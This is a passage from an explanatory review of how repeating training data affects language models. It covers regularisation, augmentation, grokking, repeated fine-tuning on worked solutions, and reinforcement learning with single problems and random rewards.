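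These comparisons kept the standard weight decay of 0.1, which the Stanford team had found far too weak for autoregressive models on repeated text. Xu and colleagues reran the contest on 100 million tokens with proper regularisation. For models with 257 million parameters, the losses were:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

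The advantage of diffusion disappears. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so this does not show that diffusion is now worse. Diffusion and autoregressive models were also comparable at 140 and 664 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. It attributed the data efficiency of diffusion mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and found that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can match or exceed that efficiency.

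The gap between 500 and 31 is therefore probably due more to poor regularisation of the autoregressive models than to diffusion. However, the rebuttal covers only small corpora. The rerun by Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of the text that Ni and colleagues used, and Ni and colleagues maintain that adding noise to an autoregressive model's inputs or parameters helps but doesn't close the gap.

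### Changing the examples on every pass

Autoregressive models can also train on a slightly different version of the text each time. Such random changes to the examples are called data augmentation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared several kinds, using a model with 150 million parameters and 75 million tokens:

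| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Reached at pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of them with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually just one | 3.870 | 60 |

A combination of reversal, prediction further ahead and a lower rate of random replacement reached 3.805. But the benefit vanished when the model had to predict one to five tokens ahead with equal frequency. Moving the middle of a text to its end lowered the minimum to 3.947 but did not delay overfitting.

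The improvement of 0.21 is partly a substitute for weight decay, which Chen and colleagues set to only 0.033. Xu and colleagues added an extra loss on partly hidden text to autoregressive models that already had strong, tuned weight decay. The gain was then 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that it is worth about 1.3 times as much text on corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. (They also report a gain of 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the score went from 45% to 55% on a test where guessing gives about 50%.)

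Augmentation can do much more when the researcher knows exactly which changes leave the answer valid. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces with it, so every rotation gives a new example with a correct answer.

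One experiment trained a general-purpose network for 100 passes over 1% of a set of 34 million molecules, which is as many examples as one pass over the full set. Without augmentation, the network at first improved with computation along the expected power law, then did worse than the law predicted as it overfitted. When the training molecules were also rotated, the loss followed almost the same curve as on fresh molecules, falling as computation to the power −0.14.

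A network with the rotation rule built into its design did better still. Its exponent was about 0.40 in single-pass training, and the same law held over the 100 passes. Ten times the computation cut its loss by about 60%, compared with 28% for the general-purpose network. The gap widened as training went on.

In both cases the researchers supplied a law of physics, which was not in the 1% sample. Text has no comparable rule, and replacing a word at random usually damages the sentence, so the model has to learn from faulty input. This may be why augmentation helps so much less with text.

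### Larger corpora

The text pretraining experiments above used corpora of at most 1.6 billion tokens, apart from the 10 billion tokens of Python, while the open model Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion. The largest Stanford models had seven parameters per unique token. At that ratio, 6 trillion tokens would require a model with 42 trillion parameters, and training it for eight passes would take about 10²⁸ operations, some 20,000 times Chinchilla's training budget. A developer with that much text will have to use far fewer parameters per token, which leaves less overfitting for strong regularisation to prevent.

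The methods look more useful where the model is already large and text is scarce, as in a specialised field or a language with few written sources. Of these experiments, the mathematics test comes closest to that situation. Weight decay, which made the biggest difference in training from scratch, did not help in that test. The gains came from smaller batches, a few more passes over the data and combining several models.

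## Why can a network improve after it has fitted its training data?

A large network usually has far more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples, so many parameter settings fit them equally well. Suppose the taxi model gets an extra input that is 1 for night journeys and 0 for the rest, but every journey in the dataset was during the day. Any value of the weight on this input then fits the data equally well. If the weight starts at a random value of 4 euros, the gradient of the loss never changes it. If night journeys cost the same as day journeys, every night prediction stays 4 euros too high, even when the training error is zero.

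Continued training can still reduce such errors, because factors other than the loss on the examples also influence the parameters. Weight decay slowly pulls the night weight towards zero. In larger networks, the noise from random batches also moves the parameters between settings that have the same loss. Even without weight decay or noise, gradient descent favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others, which researchers call its implicit bias.

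### The widest margin

Logistic regression is the simplest model with an implicit bias of this kind. It predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues analysed the case in which some flat boundary puts every training example on the correct side, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). Once training reaches such a boundary, the training error is zero but the loss is still positive. Doubling all the weights lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

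The boundary also turns as the weights grow. An example's gradient shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the closest examples soon supply nearly all of the gradient, and each step moves the boundary away from them. It approaches the position with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. After t steps, the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\ln t+\rho(t)$$

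where ŵ gives the boundary with the widest margin and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm appears because larger weights mean smaller gradients. If the length g of the weight vector grows at the rate e^(−g), then g is about ln t.

The boundary depends only on the direction of w, and the remainder's share of w falls as 1/ln t. Halving the distance from the widest margin therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Halving it again takes a trillion steps. The training loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t.

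Held-out loss is a poor guide here because, as in the Deep Bootstrap experiments, growing confidence makes wrong answers costlier. If the widest-margin boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss rises with ln t. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

| Passes | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
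|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network is overfitting throughout, judged by its held-out loss, yet it classifies more images correctly. However, most of the improvement comes before the training error reaches zero. Between passes 2,000 and 4,000, the held-out error falls by the equivalent of two images in 10,000. This could easily be noise, since the error rose by 0.7 points between passes 100 and 200. The theorem also covers only linear models trained with plain gradient descent. When Soudry and colleagues used Adam, a popular optimiser, the boundary did not approach the widest margin.

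### Grokking

Late gains can be far larger on small artificial tasks. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill the gaps in tables of arithmetic. The networks had about 400,000 parameters. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

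The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half of the equations stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near a million. With the team's usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes over the training equations. This long delay between fitting the training set and generalising is called grokking.

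In the division run, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again. A fall, a rise and a second fall within one run is called epoch-wise double descent, and Muennighoff and colleagues also saw it in some of their language-model runs. Early stopping would have ended the division run long before the network learned the rule. But waiting for a second descent is worthwhile only if the loss falls below its first minimum, and a developer cannot know whether it will while the loss is still rising.

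Power and colleagues also measured how much longer a network must train when it has fewer examples. They trained networks on different fractions of a table with 14,400 entries, each giving the result of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table (144 entries) increased the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing 5% would multiply the time by between five and eight. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared.

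### What changes beneath the jump

Although accuracy rises suddenly, the network changes gradually. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the possible pairs. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

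The network does this on several circles at once. For inputs a and b, its score for a possible answer c is approximately

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

where the α_k are positive weights. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, but a single one can't reliably identify it. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998. For k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the sum rules it out. The team checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

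Nanda and colleagues could then track the rule during training by measuring the loss with only these frequencies kept, and the training loss with them removed. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses barely moved, but the predictions depended increasingly on the rule. By pass 9,400 the rule was in place. The held-out loss fell sharply only after that, because weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rule.

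Weight decay favours the rule because fitting the data with it takes smaller weights than storing thousands of answers separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that Varma and colleagues used this idea of competition between two solutions to predict a reverse effect, "ungrokking", and then confirmed it.

The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. A network that Power and colleagues trained on division grokked without weight decay, but they used random batches, whose noise can act as a mild regulariser. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training method.

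Computing the two special losses requires knowledge of the final solution, so researchers can use them to explain a jump after it happens but not to forecast its timing.

### How long the delay lasts

The taxi model shows why the delay can be so long. Suppose each step of weight decay shrinks the night weight by 0.01%. The model may fit the daytime fares within a few hundred steps, but the night weight takes about 37,000 steps to fall from 4 euros to 10 cents.

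Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, behaves this way when there are more features than examples. The examples quickly correct the weights along the directions they cover. Along all other directions only weight decay acts, multiplying the weights at each step by

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. The delay is therefore proportional to 1/λ when λ is small. In their standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the proof implies that the held-out error stays above the chosen threshold for at least 12,000 steps. With weight decay ten times weaker, the bound is about 120,000.

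The late improvement in the taxi model comes from an assumption built into weight decay, that weights the data doesn't determine should be zero. If night journeys cost 5 euros extra, the same decay would increase the error from 1 euro to nearly 5. The theorem by Xu, Vardi and Safran avoids this problem by requiring enough examples. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number required, and larger true weights raise it further.

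Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar formula for networks:

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

The left side is the number of steps between memorising and generalising. The two norms measure the overall size of the parameters at those moments, and γ is the rate at which training shrinks them, which is ηλ for plain gradient descent. In the experiments, the squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5. The logarithm of that factor varies only from 2.0 to 3.4, so the learning rate and weight decay affect the delay much more.

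Over 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a parity task, the delay scaled with both settings roughly as the formula requires. A version of the formula that uses measurements from the moment of memorisation predicted the delay with an average error of 35%, which is accurate enough to help decide how long to wait. The proof supports the formula less than it seems to, because it treats the network as nearly linear. By the team's own estimate, this requires a width well above 2,000, and the networks had a width of 128.

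A delay can also occur without weight decay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a model in which one very weak input always reveals the label and hundreds of others are pure noise. The model quickly fits most of the training labels through chance correlations with the noise. The weight on the informative input grows slowly, like the weights along weak directions in linear regression. With 400 examples, 395 noise inputs and no weight decay, the model reached 95% held-out accuracy after a long delay. Strong weight decay prevented this improvement by keeping the weight on the informative input small.

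### When more steps cannot help

If that model has more noise inputs than training examples, it can use the noise to fit every label exactly. That leaves no error from which to learn the informative input, so held-out accuracy ends at chance however long the model trains. Grokking on arithmetic similarly requires a minimum amount of training data.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain the limit with a network that learns to add the numbers 0 to 9. The network gives each number i a position E_i, adds the positions of the two inputs and reads the answer off the total. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Both must give 14, so training pushes the positions towards

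$$E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$$

Each such pair of sums adds one equation. With enough equations, the only solution places the ten numbers at equal intervals along a line, which lets the network answer sums that were not in its training data. If there are too few, many irregular arrangements also satisfy every equation, so the data does not favour the regular one.

In this task, the predicted threshold is a training set containing about 40% of the 55 possible sums, or 22 of them. Above this size, adding examples makes the network find the regular arrangement faster. Below it, the predicted rate of progress towards that arrangement is most likely zero, in which case no number of training steps is enough. Experiments showed a threshold at about the same size.

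The 40% figure applies only to this small task, and Nanda's network needed no more than 30% of its table. By the same reasoning, though, optimisation can replace data only up to a point. Slightly above the threshold, a few extra examples can enormously reduce the number of steps needed. Only new examples or an outside assumption about the rule can help below it.

Liu and colleagues found that different learning rates and weight decay let the network generalise soon after it fitted its examples, so the long delay seen in grokking isn't a necessary stage of learning. A developer who sees grokking may do better to change these settings than to keep waiting.

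### Better transfer at the same loss

A model can also keep improving on other tasks after its held-out loss has stopped falling. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial languages. They knew the rules that generated the text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. After the models had come very close to this minimum, further training raised their accuracy on a separate classification task by 1.6 points in one language and 4.0 points in another.

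The explanation again depends on many solutions having the same loss. Text is never fully predictable, so the gradients from random batches stay noisy even at the lowest loss. The team proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this noise slowly moves the parameters to flatter regions, where small parameter changes increase the loss less. In the experiments, flatter models transferred better.

Two further comparisons support the claim that loss alone doesn't determine what a model can do. Adding a training objective designed to damage transfer hardly changed the loss (3.206 instead of 3.204) but reduced accuracy on one task from 89.9% to 83.1%. A classifier given the exact word probabilities as inputs reached only 71.2%, although those probabilities have the lowest possible loss.

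This seems to conflict with the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same corpus to a similar loss perform about equally well. But their comparison used real text, and Liu and colleagues think getting close to the minimum loss on real text currently takes too much computation. The dataset also wasn't fixed in the artificial-language experiments, since each extra step used newly generated text. The theory attributes the gain to the extra steps, which is plausible when the loss can't fall any further. A test with a fixed set of text would be more convincing.

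### Does grokking matter for language models?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking is largely confined to small algorithmic datasets and is not a practical concern when training leading models. They point out that it weakens as datasets grow, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, but Jeffares and van der Schaar object that this required making the network's starting parameters much larger.

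*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) makes the opposite claim, but mostly about accuracy on images with small changes designed to mislead the network. In its experiments, image networks became accurate on these images long after they had reached good accuracy on ordinary test images. This late gain is real, and Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that robustness can keep improving after ordinary accuracy has levelled off, but it doesn't show that ordinary accuracy makes a late jump.

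Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) reported the first evidence from a large language model in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They examined ten saved states of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, sorted training texts by when their loss settled, and matched them with similar benchmark questions. In some of these groups, accuracy rose well after the loss had levelled off, but there was no general jump in accuracy.

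This is weak evidence of grokking. OLMoE's training was close to a single pass, so the model kept training on new text during each delay, which could have caused the later improvement. The team counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stable, even if the model had not yet trained on it. It also did some fine-tuning on each saved state before running the benchmarks, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to pretraining.

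Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise the last objection themselves in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* and offer a cleaner test. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not. For five kinds of grammar, accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases before it did on the unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a large lag.

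The lag is convincing, but it only loosely resembles grokking, because the models never fitted a fixed training set and then improved after a delay. The experiment lasted 2,000 steps and used kinds of grammar chosen because a delay would be measurable in them. Phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which would make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and random divisions don't control for this. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that "grokking" may already cover several distinct mechanisms, and these delays could well be another.

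Even when grokking occurs, it may add less than it appears to. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers used the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and that the long extra training mainly connected memorised facts to those existing paths. When the training data included enough examples of combining facts, a model could stop training as soon as it had fitted the data and do as well as one trained until grokking. The extra training was potentially necessary only when such examples were scarce.

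These results give little support to the suggestion in *Agentic Large Language Models* that training language models for much longer could make up for a shortage of text through grokking. In the earlier experiments with hundreds of passes over about 100 million tokens, the gains shrank as training went on, and there was no jump like the one on modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because one short rule determines every missing entry in the table. Some of what a language model has to learn, including much of grammar, also follows general rules, but isolated facts do not. Fine-tuning on small sets of worked solutions is a more promising place to look for late improvement, because gains there can continue until the model has memorised every example.

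## What does repetition do in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

To get a language model to reason at length, developers often fine-tune it on worked solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher. These can include thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before the final answer. Good solutions are expensive to produce and check, which gives developers a reason to reuse a small set. In pretraining, about four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as fresh text, and later passes helped less and less. Far more repetition is workable when fine-tuning on worked solutions, and it seems to be necessary when the number of training steps is limited.

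### Trading examples for epochs

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues compared runs with the same number of gradient steps, up to 51,200. Each step used one example, so the number of steps was the number of examples times the number of epochs. The solutions covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation, and each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The tests were two years of AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. These are the average scores after 51,200 steps, for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and two models from the Qwen family:

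| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens that Olmo3-7B predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

For Olmo3-7B, 32 passes over 1,600 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by about 22 points, so the data gain is negative.

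The improvement stops at about the time a model has memorised its training solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using memorisation as a signal to stop training, which matters for small models. Qwen3-4B had nearly memorised its examples after 8 epochs, and by 128 epochs it had lost more than half of its score. Some of that fall may be avoidable, because the runs used no weight decay and Qwen3-4B was trained with a higher learning rate than the other two models.

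Held-out loss rose as the number of epochs increased, even though test scores improved, so it would have been a poor guide to how long to train. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern for models with 8 billion parameters and 5,000 examples. The held-out loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, but task scores held steady or improved through all eight epochs. Held-out loss here measures how well the model predicts one particular way of writing a solution, so it is a less reliable guide to capability than it seemed to be in pretraining on a fixed dataset. A model that has become confident in its own way of reasoning gets a high loss on a differently worded solution, even if it would reach the right answer.

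### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, and 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, which explains how the one-epoch model could score 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing.

A separate analysis of the GPQA answers shows how much this matters:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished answers |
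|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 41% |

Much of the headline gain on GPQA, though probably not all of it, comes from learning to finish answers, which is useful but isn't better reasoning. A model that finishes only a third of its answers is likely to finish the easier ones, so 41% on nearly all the questions may be a better result than 43% on that third. A cleaner test would make both models answer when they reach the limit.

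The learning rate is less of a worry. The team tuned it for one epoch on 51,200 examples and then used the same value in every run. This favours training for a single epoch, which still did worse than training for several.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage in an independent test. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 640 steps in three ways:

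| Examples | Examples per step | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| About 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| About 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |

Eight passes over the small set worked better than one pass over the large set. Eight passes over the large set worked better still, though that run also processed eight times as many examples in total. One epoch may do worse partly because training stops while the model is still changing. In longer runs, scores on several tasks outside mathematics first fell, then rose above their starting level.

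The experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues with different teachers are consistent with this. When an 8-billion-parameter model had written the solutions, 16 passes over 400 examples gave Olmo3-7B an average of 26.1%, and 16 passes over 1,600 gave 35.5%. With a weak teacher of 0.6 billion parameters, the best score did not improve with the larger budget. So more good examples help if the developer can make enough passes over them, and the negative gain from adding data applies to tight step budgets.

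### Old abilities and new ones

A model probably doesn't learn much new mathematics from 400 solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. In support of this, Olmo3-7B did about as well when they trained it only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, scoring 40.0% on AIME 2024 after 16 epochs, compared with 37.3% when trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may have helped. The model seems to learn the habit of working through a problem, and whether the solutions reach the right answer seems to matter less.

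In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) separated old abilities from new ones more directly. The study started with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 94.7% of a set of competition problems when forced to reason first, but reasoned in only 39% of its answers otherwise. Training the model on its own correct solutions raised that share to 100% and left its accuracy when reasoning at about 95%. The results were the same whether the model was trained on 4,480 solutions once or 579 solutions about eight times each.

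The difference appeared later. After another epoch of training on everyday instructions, the model that had seen repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. A third model had visited the same 579 problems just as often but with a new solution each time, and it lost nothing. Repeating the texts therefore caused the weakness, not the small number of problems. The loss was also shallow. In harsher tests where the drop was larger, five steps of training on reasoning restored nearly all of it. (This all concerns training that adjusts a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and started a new one, the same epoch of instructions did no harm.)

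Sheikh then tried a skill the model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The model solved 0.2% of problems at the start. With the same number of steps, one pass over many solutions raised this to 66.3%, and repeated passes over a few to 37.9%. The data gain was now positive, at 28 points.

This is a single artificial task, but the contrast makes sense. A few examples repeated many times can show a model which of its existing abilities to use, but to learn a new procedure, the model needs examples that cover the procedure's different cases. The success of 1,600 solutions is therefore probably better evidence of how much the model had learned in pretraining than of how little data a new ability requires.

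### Fixed prompts, new attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on new solutions each time it revisits a problem, because it writes them itself. The developer supplies the problems, called prompts, and the model writes several attempts at each. A checker then scores the attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running a program against tests.

A second epoch over the same prompts therefore trains the model on different text, because the model writes new attempts each time and has changed since the first epoch.

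The attempts themselves come from the model's own parameters and from chance. What the checker adds is the reward, which tells the training process which attempts succeeded. If a share p of the attempts at a problem succeed, one right-or-wrong verdict carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when half the attempts succeed, 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does, and nothing when all succeed or all fail.

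Whether this counts as information from outside the dataset depends on the checker. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares each attempt with an answer that was in the dataset from the start, and an AIME answer contains at most 10 bits. In that narrow sense the dataset is fixed, and training uses computation to find which lines of reasoning lead to the stored answer. Program tests, or the rules of a game in self-play, can check a much wider range of attempts.

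The most common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward r_i, and the group has mean reward r̄ and standard deviation s, the weight of the attempt in the gradient is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

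That is a reason to return to prompts of medium difficulty. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses prompts with a success rate near one half and has the model write new attempts at them. The model improved faster at first, but heavy reuse could make it level off sooner, and ordinary training eventually caught up. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that when the total number of prompts processed was held constant and reuse was moderate, the result depended mainly on the number of steps and much less on how many of the prompts were unique.

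### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, repeatedly on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave nearly the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

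Another problem that worked well was to calculate the speed of the wind on a sail. The model could almost solve it before training, giving the correct value of about 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time. Its average test score still rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when it trained on the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on the geometry problem. This resembles grokking, but weight decay, which often drives grokking, made almost no difference. A term rewarding varied output contributed to the late gains, which suggests that the model was still learning from new ways of solving the problem. The model wrote 1,024 attempts per step, so by step 1,400 it had trained on about 1.4 million texts. It did not overfit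 until then, when its solutions to the sail problem filled with multilingual gibberish while its answers to the test problems stayed normal.

The large gain is mostly not new mathematics. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of improving the same model:

| Method | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| No training, with the solved sail problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
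| Reward for any answer in the required format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for the right answer to the sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Reward for right answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

About 29 of the 37 points that the sail problem added on MATH500 are available from a reward for format alone. The untrained model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses, and in about 40% it repeated itself at the end. The remaining 7 points do seem to depend on rewarding the right answer. (The team reported the best saved state of each run as judged by the test benchmarks, so all the trained scores are slightly too high.)

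The starting model also matters a great deal. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different family, rose from 40.8% to only 45.8% with the sail problem, and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also raise scores in physics, chemistry and biology, as one would expect if the training draws out a general habit. Wang's team points out that training on one problem does not save computation.

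### Rewards without information

If reinforcement learning mainly draws out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

A random reward is unrelated to the attempt, so the updates it causes cancel out on average and can't explain the gain. Researchers disagree about what does. One possible cause is clipping, which limits how far a training step may change the probability of a token and may favour whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied, without using any information in the rewards.

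Memorised test problems may also explain the gains from random rewards. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that rewarding incorrect answers helped Qwen models but not Llama or OLMo, and links the gains to memorised answers.

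However, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2. The earlier version came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on 5 billion more tokens of a mix with more high-quality and task-focused text. Each version was trained 16 times on the same attempts with the same random rewards. With attempts written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With attempts written by the earlier version, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points respectively.

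The best of 16 runs raised the later model's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, but picking that run by its test score uses the correct answers, which the random rewards were supposed to keep out. The averages don't have this problem, and they still show that the same training signal can affect two models with the same architecture very differently. Much of what reinforcement learning achieves evidently depends on the data used in the previous stage.

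### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

One way to test whether training adds ability is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a p = 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises p from 1% to 50% makes the model far more useful but hardly changes its chance of success over 256 attempts. If training adds an ability that the original model lacked, there should still be a gap between the two models after 256 attempts.

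Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran this test on 120 AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also built a hybrid, in which the original model writes the text but takes the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ:

| Attempts per problem | Original model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
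| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Training nearly doubled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the original model did as well when each was given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025 and concluded that such training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

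But lucky guesses also count as successes. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The original model gave more than nine different answers per 16 attempts, compared with eight after training, so it may have benefited more from luck. The test therefore probably overstates what the original model could do by reasoning.

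The change is concentrated in a small share of tokens. In the main experiment, the hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Training also taught the model which word to choose at a particular point in an argument. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted the word by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

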